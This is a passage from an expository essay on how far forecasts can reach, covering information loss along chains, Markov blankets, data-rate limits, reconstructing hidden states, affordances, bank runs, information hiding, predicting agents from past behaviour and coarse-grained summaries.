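I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M)

However well the trader analyses the price, her forecast can't contain more information about the mill than the price did. We can write the information that M and Y together give about X in two ways. It equals I(X;M) plus whatever Y adds for someone who already knows M, which is zero under mediation. It also equals I(X;Y) plus whatever M adds for someone who already knows Y, which can't be negative. So I(X;M) is at least as large as I(X;Y).

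Suppose the mill has one of eight equally likely plans. Identifying it takes three yes-or-no questions, so the trader is missing 3 bits of information. The exchange shows her only whether the mill is buying or selling. If four plans lead to buying and four to selling, she gains 1 bit and four plans remain, so her chance of naming the right one rises from one in eight to one in four.

A signal with two values carries at most 1 bit, and often less. If only one of the eight plans leads to "selling", the signal carries about 0.54 bits on average, because she usually sees "buying", which leaves seven plans possible. If the signal splits the plans evenly but is wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits.

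The missing bits may not matter. If Friday's price depends only on whether the mill buys or sells, the trader has everything she needs. Conversely, a signal can contain all the information and still be useless. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The mutual information between its input and output is as high as it can be, because the output completely determines the input. The data-processing inequality therefore limits the best possible forecaster, and a real one may do much worse.

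### What survives a long chain

News of a distant harvest may pass through many people before it reaches the exchange. Suppose each person passes on a yes-or-no answer and gets it wrong with probability δ. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives (1 − 2δ)² as the largest share of the information that can survive each link. If δ is 10 per cent, each link keeps at most 64 per cent of the information it receives. After ten links, at most 1.2 per cent remains, and the last listener is right about 55 per cent of the time.

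If each link makes an error 1 per cent of the time, the last listener is right 91 per cent of the time after ten links and 57 per cent after a hundred. A trader ten links from the farm can still use the report, though the information would eventually disappear in a longer chain.

Attard (2026), in *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, sets out what this kind of steady decline requires. Each stage must depend only on the one before, and there must be a fixed limit below 100 per cent on the share of information that any link keeps. If the links get better along the chain, there may be no such limit, even though every link loses some information. For example, if the error is 10 per cent at the first link and halves at each one after that, the last listener is right about 83 per cent of the time even in a very long chain.

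John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general argument in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and garble it. Information about the first message can never increase along a chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further link loses almost nothing. A link that loses nothing must preserve some feature of the message exactly. For instance, if players garble the words but always keep the same number of them, the length of the original message is preserved.

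The links can also be moments in time. In a sealed box of gas, chaos soon makes any record of the molecules' positions useless for prediction. But the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same, so a forecaster who knows them today can still use them much later. (The same idea explains why a coarse summary can reach further than a detailed description, which is a subject of its own.)

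Erik and colleagues state the theorem more precisely, for any Markov chain of variables that either are discrete or have a continuous probability density. The feature that survives is the probability distribution for the first message given the latest one, which converges as the chain gets longer. The surviving information need not be simple or small, because the theorem also holds for a chain of perfect copies, where everything survives.

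People often summarise the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the essay by Erik and colleagues, explains why this is wrong: information can travel any distance even if no link ever preserves anything exactly. Wentworth's own example shows how. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 mm in every cut. No string is an exact copy of any other. But each generation has twice as many strings, so the errors in their average length shrink. The variance that each generation adds to the average is

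½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 mm²

The average therefore stays within about 1 mm of the original length, however many generations pass. With only one string per generation, the typical error would reach 10 mm after a hundred copies and keep growing.

The theorem is also of little use at the distances where people usually need information. Erik and colleagues point out that the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased it by the time any signal reaches another galaxy. The theorem describes endless chains, in which that speed is lost. To work out how much information survives the ten or twenty links in front of her, a forecaster needs to know the loss at each link.

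Intermediaries can reduce the loss by repeating themselves. In the chain with 10 per cent errors, if each person sends the answer three times and the next takes the majority, the error at each link falls to 2.8 per cent. Longer chains need more repeats per link, which makes plain repetition slow. Ling and Scarlett describe a faster method in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (2021). In their model, every relay sends one bit per time step over a noisy link and chooses it using everything it has received so far. Their method gets a single yes-or-no answer to the end in a time proportional to the length of the chain, with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Nobody yet knows the highest possible speed, according to *Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks* (2023).

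Language models that process one another's text also form a chain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate text repeatedly and found that distortions accumulated, at a rate that depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain. Careful prompting reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

### An agent's boundary as a mediator

A mediator can also surround an agent. Everything that affects the trader's thinking during the day reaches her through her eyes and ears, and her thinking affects the exchange only through what she says and types. These inputs and outputs form a *Markov blanket*, which *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) defines as the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent. A rival who knew the trader's whole blanket could learn nothing more about her thoughts by studying the weather or the other traders,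 but still wouldn't know what she was thinking.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used them to describe the physical boundaries of living things and other systems that persist. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that writers often confuse the two uses. A "Pearl blanket" is a well-supported tool for simplifying a model, but it can settle few philosophical questions. A "Friston blanket" is meant to be a real boundary in the world, which requires much stronger assumptions.

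Critics doubt that real agents satisfy those assumptions. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists several objections: some systems interact too strongly with their surroundings, some exchange matter with them, and many seem to have more than one possible blanket. It responds by letting the blanket move and change to follow a flame or an animal that replaces its own material.

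History is another source of leaks. Suppose the trader and her broker discussed a sale by phone last week. The line is silent today, but both remember the call, so their plans remain related even once we know exactly what the phone is doing now. A boundary that includes only the present state can therefore fail even if all contact has passed through it. A full transcript of their calls would mediate between them.

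*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tested thin boundaries in a simulation where two chemicals react and spread, forming spots that grow and divide like simple organisms. If the edge of a spot were a Markov blanket, the inside and outside would be independent once the state of the edge was known. Accounting for the flow of chemicals across the edge removed about 38 per cent of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but it increased the apparent dependence in a check that allowed for nonlinear relationships. Accounting for the concentration at the edge removed only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence.

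A thick band, 24 pixels wide, did separate the inside from the outside. But a 16-pixel band did the same for empty areas between the spots, so most of the separation comes from how chemicals spread rather than from the spots. The simulation shows that a visible edge needn't be a Markov blanket and that finding a blanket isn't enough to identify an agent, though one simulated chemical system can't establish whether the same is true of foxes or traders.

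A leak often helps a forecaster because it lets through information that the blanket would have blocked. How much it helps depends on how many bits get out and how quickly they go out of date.

### Tracking a chaotic system through a narrow channel

Information about a chaotic system goes out of date at a known rate. In the fish pond, a position θ on a circle determines the density. A forecaster who starts with 20 binary digits of θ loses one digit every week.

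Now suppose that an assistant at the pond can measure θ exactly but can send the forecaster only one digit every two weeks. Each time, the assistant sends the first digit that she doesn't yet have. Her net loss is then half a digit a week, so her 20 digits last about 40 weeks. In general, if she starts with B bits, the system generates h bits per step and the channel carries R bits per step, she loses track after about

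T = B / (h − R)

steps, as long as R is less than h. With h = 1 and B = 20, the results are:

| Channel capacity (bits per week) | Weeks until she loses track |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The *data-rate theorem* gives this threshold for a wide class of systems. Hafstein and Kawan (2018), in *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints*, describe an observer who knows the system's rules and receives messages from a sensor that sees its exact state. Given a good enough starting estimate, the observer can keep the error below any chosen tolerance forever only if the channel's capacity is above the system's *topological entropy*, the rate at which the number of distinguishable paths grows. Yang and Liberzon (2025), in *Topological entropy of nonlinear time-varying systems*,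 explain that topological entropy is the upper limit of the system's possible entropy rates under different long-run patterns of behaviour. The fish pond's topological entropy is 1 bit per week.

With a channel of 1 bit per week, the forecaster can keep 20 digits indefinitely, so she always knows the pond's present state well. But on any given day, she can still forecast only about 20 weeks ahead.

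The forecast also depends on which bits come through. Suppose a simple gauge replaces the assistant and reports each week which half of the circle θ is in. This also carries 1 bit per week, but the bit is the first digit of θ, which the rule is about to delete. Once her original 20 digits run out, the forecaster never knows more than one digit of θ. The assistant did better by choosing digits that would still matter 20 weeks later. Prices are more like the gauge, since nobody designs them to carry the information a forecaster will need next.

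Even a well-designed price can carry only limited information. If the exchange publishes one price a day, from a thousand possible values, it releases at most 10 bits a day. If the traders' stocks and plans generate 50 bits of new information a day, an agent who sees only the price can't keep track of it all. She may not need to, since many of those bits may not affect what she wants to forecast.

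The assistant could also send the digits over a noisy line. *Metric and topological entropy bounds for optimal coding of stochastic dynamical systems* (2016) proves that noise in the channel doesn't raise the threshold if the system itself is noise-free and the channel's capacity, after allowing for errors, exceeds the topological entropy. The proof shows only that a suitable code exists, and its method would be impractical.

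Noise in the system is a more serious problem. Hafstein and Kawan credit Andrey Savkin with showing that the required channel capacity becomes infinite if noise affects the system and the observer wants an arbitrarily small error. Each random shock has infinitely many digits, and the observer needs more of them as her tolerance shrinks. If she accepts a fixed error larger than the shocks, a finite capacity is enough. Savkin's *Analysis and synthesis of networked control systems* extends topological entropy to such uncertain systems.

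Hafstein and Kawan add that methods working close to the threshold are fragile. Topological entropy can jump when the system changes slightly, and the starting estimate may have to be far more accurate than the error the observer will tolerate. To keep the error always within a fixed multiple of its starting size, an observer must meet a different threshold, the *restoration entropy*, which is at least as high.

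Control also has a data-rate theorem. According to *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004), a controller can keep a system within a chosen region only if it receives information at least as fast as the system generates information relevant to that task. That rate may be much lower than the rate an observer needs. In one of the paper's examples, a chaotic system generates 1 bit per step, but keeping its state between 0 and 1 requires no information.

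For linear systems the threshold is easy to calculate. If a disturbance triples at every step, the controller needs more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per step to stop it growing. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) shows that the minimum rate is the same when there is noise in both the system and its measurements. This doesn't contradict Savkin's result, because Nair and Evans's controller only has to keep the average squared size of the state bounded, while Savkin's observer must be able to make its error arbitrarily small.

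### Rebuilding a hidden state from a long record

A series of readings can reveal something that no single reading does. Suppose foxes are too shy to count, but the number of hares is multiplied each year by 1.5 − 0.01F, where F is the number of foxes at the start of the year. If one count finds 1,000 hares and a count a year later finds 1,200, the multiplier is 1.2, so there were 30 foxes at the start of that year.

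Floris Takens proved in 1981 that repeated measurements of a single quantity can identify the full state of a smooth deterministic system. If the state has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive readings are enough for almost all such systems and measurements. A forecaster can then predict without knowing the system's rules, by searching the record for similar sequences of readings.

The theorem is compatible with the data-processing inequality because it assumes exact readings, and an exact number has infinitely many digits. Its mediator is the whole series of readings, which can carry as much information as the hidden state.

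Real readings contain noise, and reconstruction can magnify it. If each hare count may be wrong by 2 per cent, the true growth factor could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25 and the number of foxes anywhere from 25 to 35, an error of about 16 per cent. A longer record can reduce the uncertainty, but Judd and Smith's result on indistinguishable states means that in a chaotic system some of it remains even with an infinite record.

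Even without noise, close matches are rare in a system with many dimensions, such as Galla and Farmer's games. To find a past state that matches the present one to within a tenth of the range in every dimension, the forecaster needs very roughly 10^d records, where d is the number of dimensions. Three dimensions require 1,000 records and ten require ten billion, which would take 27 million years to collect at one a day.

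The rules may also change while the record is growing. If the foxes learn a better way to hunt, the forecaster can no longer use the old hare counts to work out how many foxes there are. She could treat the foxes' skill as part of the state, so that the rules stay fixed, but this adds dimensions and makes good matches even rarer. She will usually face one problem or the other when a group of agents keeps learning.

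Finally, reconstruction works only if the hidden quantity affects what the forecaster measures. Takens's theorem covers "almost all" measurements, and in most physical systems a measurement would be an exception only by a strange coincidence, but agents can create exceptions on purpose. If the rival who plans to sell everything on Friday morning trades exactly as usual until then, no record of earlier prices, however long and accurate, will reveal the plan.

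## What do affordances show, and what do they hide?

Until Friday morning, other traders can buy wheat from the rival who plans to sell everything, or sell wheat to that rival, just as they can with a rival who has no such plan. The psychologist James Gibson invented the word *affordances* for opportunities like these. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, defines the affordances of the environment as what it provides an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance is thus an action that a thing or another agent makes possible for a given agent.

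What something affords depends on who the agent is. A surface affords sitting if it is flat and at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a dog. Affordances don't depend on what the agent wants at the moment. Gibson's example is a postbox, which affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter to post. The postbox affords this only where there is a postal service, but people can use it without knowing how the service sorts the mail.

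Gibson thought that we notice what a thing affords before we notice its separate features, and that nobody could notice all of those features. Noticing affordances saves effort, but agents with many different inner states can offer the same opportunity for action. Gibson points out that a thief may look like an honest person. Both may offer to look after your bag.

Other agents offer the richest affordances because they respond. As Gibson wrote, "Behavior affords behavior". *An Ecological-Enactivist Account of Interpersonal Affordances* (Meyer, 2024) compares these affordances to the valid moves in a game, which depend on what the previous player did. In one example, one partner sulks and the other pretends not to notice, until neither can see a way out of the quarrel.

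Donald Norman brought the word *affordance* into design in 1988, and designers soon began using it for anything on a screen that looked clickable. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, separates real affordances from perceived ones. Every screen within reach affords touching, but only some screens respond. A closed glass door can look like an open doorway, and people walk into it. Norman (2008) proposed the word *signifier* for a perceivable clue to what is possible or what is going on. An empty platform signals to someone running for a train that it has left, though this clue is less reliable in a busy station where many trains share the platform.

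### Two banks that pay on demand

Suppose that North Bank and South Bank each owe their customers £100 million. Each keeps £10 million in cash and has lent out the rest. North's loans are worth £100 million, so it could pay everyone and have £10 million left. South's loans have gone bad and are worth only £60 million, so it is *insolvent* (it owes more than it has). On an ordinary day, some customers take money out, others pay money in, and each bank's cash easily covers the difference. Both banks therefore have the affordance of letting customers withdraw money, and a customer at the counter can't tell which one is insolvent.

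Watching for longer doesn't help her. After each withdrawal, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds that the bank is insolvent by

P(bank pays | insolvent) / P(bank pays | solvent)

On ordinary days both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. Ten thousand successful withdrawals leave her as unsure about the bank's finances as she was at the start. Her forecast that the bank will pay tomorrow still comes true every day, whichever bank she uses.

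Then a rumour starts a run, and all the customers want their money at once. Assume the central bank lends cash to any bank with enough good loans to offer as security, since without this help even a solvent bank can run out of cash. North pays everybody, but South closes after paying out about £70 million, and the customers at the back of the queue get nothing.

The customer's forecast horizon depends on a difference she can't see. Say a run has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and she wants to be at least 95 per cent sure that she could still get her money out. If she knew that her bank was South, and that any run would close it, her horizon would be about 5 years, because 0.99⁵ is 0.951. If she knew it was North, there would be no limit. If she thinks the two equally likely, the probability after t years is

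½ + ½ × 0.99ᵗ

which stays above 95 per cent for 10 years. That answer is well calibrated across many such customers, but it is twice as long as it should be for everyone at South and far too short for everyone at North.

Real bank runs are rarely random, since they often begin when somebody discovers the bank's losses. According to California's banking regulator, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars on a single day in March 2023, and the bank closed the next morning. Its published accounts had already shown large losses on its bonds, but customers who judged the bank only by whether withdrawals worked could not see that it was weak.

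### Hiding as a design rule

Software engineers deliberately hide how each part of a program works. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) made *information hiding* a rule for dividing a program into modules, parts that different people can write separately. Its example is a program that indexes lines of text, such as book titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then lists all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can find "Rivers of France" under F as well as R.

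In the conventional design, each module carries out one step of the work, and all of them rely on the exact format of the stored text. In Parnas's alternative, one module manages the stored text, and the others access it only through simple requests, such as one for the fourth letter of the second word in line 9. If the programmers later pack the letters into memory differently, they have to change every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative.

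The two designs can use the same methods and could even produce identical running programs, but they differ in how much each programmer has to know about the others' work. Under Parnas's design, someone who writes the printing module can expect it to work in ten years, even if her colleagues have rewritten the storage module five times by then. She can't predict where in memory the letters will be. Because the design hides the storage module's internals, she can't predict them as far ahead, but she can predict the service the module provides further ahead.

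Parnas admitted that even his better design revealed too much. It fixed the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, which no other module needed to know, and this ruled out some good ways of writing that module. He also warned that constant requests between modules could slow a program down. His evidence was limited to a small program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and which his students had built successfully. Programmers have since made information hiding standard practice.

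A stable interface helps a forecaster only while someone keeps the service behind it working. Programmers who rewrite the storage module check that it still gives the right replies. South Bank offers the same service as North but can't keep providing it during a run. Deposit insurance covers ordinary customers' deposits up to a limit, and within that limit they need to forecast only whether the insurer will pay.

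### What past behaviour leaves open

The bank's customer has seen it only on ordinary days. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer in her position can infer about what an agent will do in a new situation. They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and chooses the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume the model is right about what each action does in the situations already observed. The observer sees the circumstances, the actions and the results, but not the model.

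Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In the record so far, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prefers B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40 per cent of the earlier patients had that level naturally. Two different internal models fit the whole record equally well but disagree about the new patients:

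| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, in the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, in the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would keep choosing B, and one with the second would switch to A. Nobody can tell from the record which model the AI has.

The record still sets limits. Among the 40 per cent of earlier patients who already had the right blood pressure, B worked for all and A for half. They therefore give B an advantage of 20 percentage points over the whole group. Nobody has seen what the treatments do to the other 60 per cent at that blood pressure, so the AI might believe anything from A working for all of them and B for none to the reverse. B's total advantage in the AI's model must therefore lie between

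0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. She could rule one out if more of the earlier patients had resembled the new ones. Suppose a share p of the earlier patients already had the right blood pressure, and B again worked for all of these and A for half. B's advantage would then be at least 0.5p − (1 − p). If p were more than two thirds, this would be positive, and she would know the AI won't choose A.

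Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows only that something about a certain factor has changed but not how, she can rule out nothing, however long the record is. The limits also widen if the agent's model is only roughly accurate. In the example, allowing an error of 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities stretches the range to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the agent is pursuing a goal that may have no connection with the recorded results, the record gives no limits.

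The same reasoning shows which past events would have helped the bank's customer. Seeing both banks pay out £30 million in a week would not have helped her tell them apart, but seeing customers demand £80 million would have, because South would have failed. A test is most useful when it is close to the situation she is worried about. These limits apply only to someone who relies on behaviour, not to an auditor who reads the bank's loan files.

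### Seeing usefulness instead of truth

Gibson believed that animals see affordances as they really are. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue in *The interface theory of perception* that evolution has shaped perception to hide the truth, much as the icons on a computer's desktop hide its circuits. Dragonflies, for example, find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light. This works well in the wild, but oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect such light, and dragonflies lay eggs on them that cannot survive. Male jewel beetles in Australia ignored females in favour of discarded beer bottles that were brown, glossy and dimpled like the females. Like the run on the banks, the tombstones and bottles separated two things that had always gone together for these insects.

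Hoffman and colleagues simulated evolution with different ways of perceiving. Those tuned to the benefits an animal would get drove out those tuned to the real structure of the world. Accurate perception survived only when benefits rose or fell steadily with the quantity perceived. For example, a frog's eggs might need moderately salty water. If the frog can distinguish only two kinds of pool, it does better to see "good" and "bad" than "less salty" and "more salty", because both the less salty and the more salty pools include some that are good and some that are bad. They conclude that even space, time and physical objects are parts of a human interface, which is a much stronger claim than that perception makes mistakes.

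The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected, in comments published by Leiter Reports (2019), that the winners also perceived something accurately, namely the benefits. On this view, the simulations compare two kinds of accurate perception, and the experimenters made sure that only one would be rewarded. Other critics have called the rejected views straw men. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, the theory's defenders reply that they tested every possible definition of accurate perception and none could compete.

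A more damaging result comes from giving the simulated animals more tasks. The frog that sees water only as "good" or "bad" for its eggs can't find the fresh pools where the best fly larvae live. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that chose among 11 levels of a resource but saw each level only as red or green. They counted perception as accurate if every level of one colour was lower than every level of the other. The benefit of each level varied from task to task, but an agent had to see each level as the same colour in every task.

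With a single task, agents with inaccurate perception won in 92 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman and colleagues had found. Agents with accurate perception won in most of the simulations with 200 tasks and in 97 per cent of those with 2,000. The most successful agents divided the levels about evenly into low and high, which gave them some useful information whatever the task.

This is a strong reply to the claim that evolution always favours inaccurate perception, but its agents always knew which task they faced, and the "accurate" ones could tell only high from low. The result also depends on perception staying the same when the perceiver's goals change, which psychologists dispute. Defenders of the claim have published further theorems in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They take these to show that natural selection supports accurate perception only under very restrictive assumptions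 about benefits.

A forecaster can use this result without deciding whether space and time are real. The more ways an agent deals with others, the more of their inner state it has reason to track. Someone who only withdraws cash needs to know only whether the bank pays, and the two banks look alike to her. If she is also considering buying the bank's shares, lending it money or working there, she has reason to find out what its loans are worth.

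### Uses that nobody has listed

The forecasters discussed so far all knew the possible outcomes, even when they couldn't predict which one would occur. Gibson noted that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody can finish such a list, and that this makes evolution unpredictable in a deeper way than chaos does. Even if planets move chaotically, astronomers know in advance that positions and speeds will describe them. By contrast, which features of an organism matter depends on what its parts turn out to be useful for, and no algorithm can list all the uses of a part.

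Stuart Kauffman has often illustrated this with the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish level in the water and probably evolved from a lung. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. The swim bladder made this possible without causing it, which Longo and colleagues call *enablement*. Kauffman and Andrea Roli later made the link with Gibson explicit. In a passage quoted in *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*, they describe possible uses as "affordances seized by heritable variation and natural selection". If each new use makes others possible, the set of possible futures keeps changing, and nobody can write equations for how life will evolve.

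Longo and colleagues also point out that the universe is far too young to have tried every protein. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains of 200 amino acids. Evolution can reach only a tiny fraction of them, so history affects which ones exist. We can still describe all the possibilities as "every chain of 200 amino acids", but it is difficult to list what the proteins might be good for.

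Many forecasts don't need such a list. An insurer can predict about how many houses will burn down next year without listing every way a fire can start. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that physicists found the gas laws by studying pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the particles. They also note that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently. A forecaster who didn't know which animals would evolve might still have guessed that good eyes would appear more than once.

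A probability forecast can also include "something not on this list" as one of its outcomes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate its probability. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 insects, and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species in the collection. The chance that the next insect belongs to a species she hasn't caught yet is then about 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. She can estimate this without being able to describe any of the missing species.

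The estimate assumes that she keeps sampling the same population in the same way. But evolution keeps changing the population, and a new use can alter even the broadest quantities. Before some bacteria began to release oxygen by photosynthesis, the air contained almost none. A forecast that this would continue would have been right for hundreds of millions of years, then completely wrong. Similarly, a 1970 list of ways to withdraw money would not have included a mobile phone. A forecast based on that list could still have been right about how much cash customers would need on an ordinary day, but it would have underestimated how fast a run could empty a bank.

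Longo and colleagues' argument counts against complete, detailed forecasts of evolution, but not against all forecasts. A broad forecast reaches far ahead if new uses leave the quantity it describes roughly unchanged, though the forecaster can often judge whether they will only from past experience.

### Unpredictable on purpose

Some agents hide because others are trying to predict them. Gibson describes a good hiding place as one concealed from nearly every point where an observer could be. A hare in an open field has no such place, but it can still make its next move hard to predict. In 1970 the biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver collected examples of prey that zigzag, loop or spin when a predator attacks. They called this behaviour *protean*, after Proteus, a Greek god who escaped capture by changing shape. They argued that it is an evolved defence, not just panic, and that it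 works because the predator can't predict in detail what the prey will do next.

Suppose a hare has a 20 per cent chance of changing direction at each stride. The chance that it is still on the same line is 80 per cent after one stride, 51 per cent after three and 11 per cent after ten. A fox that aims at a point ten strides ahead on that line will usually miss. As in matching pennies, knowing the exact probabilities wouldn't help the fox much. If the hare instead followed a fixed rule, such as turning left whenever the fox got within two metres, it would escape only until foxes learned the rule.

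Prey needn't be unpredictable in every respect. Paolo Domenici and colleagues reported in 2008 that cockroaches escape in one of a few preferred directions, at roughly 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the threat. A predator can therefore be fairly sure that the cockroach won't run towards it, but can't be sure which of these directions it will take.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to apes and people in 1997. He argued that when rivals can read one another's intentions, being hard to read is an advantage, so evolution should have given us some ability to act randomly. Laboratory evidence had seemed to show the opposite. Willem Wagenaar's 1972 survey of experiments found that people asked to produce random sequences generally do it badly. Most often they switch between the options too much and avoid long runs of the same one.

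People choose more randomly when they have a reason to. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found in 1992 that people's choices were closer to random when they played a game like matching pennies against an opponent than when they tried to imitate a coin. Allen Neuringer had found in 1986 that students could learn to produce sequences that passed several statistical tests of randomness if they saw their test results as they practised. These experiments fit Miller's view that the ability evolved for outwitting rivals, but practice may explain it just as well.

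Even experts' choices can follow a slight pattern. In a 2001 study of professional tennis matches, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that servers won the point about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as game theory predicts. But they switched sides slightly too often for their choices to be random.

A player's habit of switching sides helps an opponent predict only a choice or two ahead. Suppose the player switches between two sides 60 per cent of the time, and each choice depends only on the one before. An opponent who predicts a switch will be right about the next choice 60 per cent of the time. For the choice after that, the best forecast is the player's current side, which is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Three choices ahead, the best forecast is right 50.4 per cent of the time.

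## What does a coarser description gain, and what does it give up?

Nobody can predict with much confidence whether a tennis player will serve left or right three points from now, but the share of next season's serves that will go left is fairly easy to forecast. The seasonal forecast works further ahead because it ignores the order of the serves and treats all sequences with the same number of serves to the left as one outcome.

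A *coarse-graining* is a function, z = f(x), that gives each detailed state x a summary z, usually the same summary for many different states. On the wheat exchange, x might be every trader's stocks, cash and intentions, and z the number of traders who are buying. A forecaster who keeps only z can no longer tell which traders are buying. She gains most when the summary has *closure*, which means that someone who knows only the summary can predict its future as well as someone who knows all the detail.

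### A mill with two reasons to buy

Suppose a mill is always in one of three states. In A1 it is buying wheat to fill its own silos, in A2 it is buying for an export customer, and in B it isn't buying. The wheat trader can see whether the mill is buying but not why, so her summary merges A1 and A2 into a single state, A.

If the mill stops buying with probability 0.1 each week, whatever its reason for buying, she loses nothing by merging A and B. A mill that is buying today will keep buying for the next five weeks with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Knowing the reason wouldn't change that figure, so the summary "A or B" is closed.

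Now suppose a mill with an export customer stops with probability 0.5 each week, while a mill that is filling its silos still stops with probability 0.1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a mill never switches between these reasons while it is buying. If the trader thinks the two reasons equally likely, she puts the chance of a stop next week at 30 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. The mill's record helps her, because a mill that keeps buying for months probably isn't exporting. After ten more weeks of buying, she puts the chance of a stop at just over 10 per cent, which is nearly right. But in the early weeks, anyone who knows the mill's reason will forecast better than she can.

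Merging states requires what mathematicians call *strong lumpability*, which means that any two detailed states with the same summary have the same total probability of moving to each of the other summaries. Otherwise, no single set of probabilities describes the summary correctly from every starting state. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a summary that is closed while people only observe the system may not be closed once they intervene. For example, if the government bans exports, mills that were buying for export stop buying at once while the others continue, even if the two groups had behaved identically until then.

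Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a more general condition for closure, which also covers systems with memory:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

The left side is the information that the summary's history gives about the summary's future, and the right side is the information that the full detailed history gives about that same future. If they are equal, the extra detail doesn't help predict the summary. Rosas and colleagues prove that the summary then also contains every difference that affects its future, so someone who wants to steer it can ignore the detail too, provided that X leaves out nothing important. They compare this to software, where a computer running the command c = a + b produces a value of c that depends on a and b, but not on what individual electrons are doing.

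One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a molecule picked at random moves to the other chamber with probability q. With n molecules, z of them on the left, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are on the left but not on which ones, so z is closed, meaning that forecasting it requires only its current value. For 40 molecules, a forecaster can track z, which has 41 possible values, instead of the full arrangement, which has about a trillion.

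Even with closure, her horizon is limited. If q is one half and all 40 molecules start on the left, the best forecast for z moves from 40 towards 20, covering 2.5 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. After 200 steps it is 20.1, practically the long-run average, so the forecast has lost its skill. Knowing every molecule's position would not have made the forecast skilful for any longer.

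A summary can also be closed but useless. If f gives every state the same value, anyone can predict z forever. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed as well, because neither the detail nor its own history helps predict it. In the cellular automaton called rule 150, run on a ring of cells, the number of black cells stays odd forever if it starts odd, but hardly anyone needs to know that. Searching for a summary that is both closed and useful takes a lot of work because the number of possible groupings grows quickly, from 52 for five states to 115,975 for ten.

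In real systems, closure is usually approximate, so *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree. It measures the *defect*, the extent to which the coarse rules fail to reproduce the behavior that the detailed rules produce.

John Wentworth, who wrote *The Telephone Theorem*, has suggested that chaos produces good summaries, such as the energy of a gas in a sealed box. On this view, many everyday concepts describe the few quantities that chaos doesn't scramble. Wentworth accepts that we have to observe a given system to find out how few it has. Living things preserve far more than a gas does. Cells copy genes so accurately that a tiny difference in one molecule can matter many generations later, and people lock their doors to keep their belongings where they put them.

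### Ten thousand shoppers

The most familiar way to get a predictable summary is to average over many independent events. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each toss a fair coin to choose between two brands of flour. The share who choose the first brand has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/10,000) = 0.005

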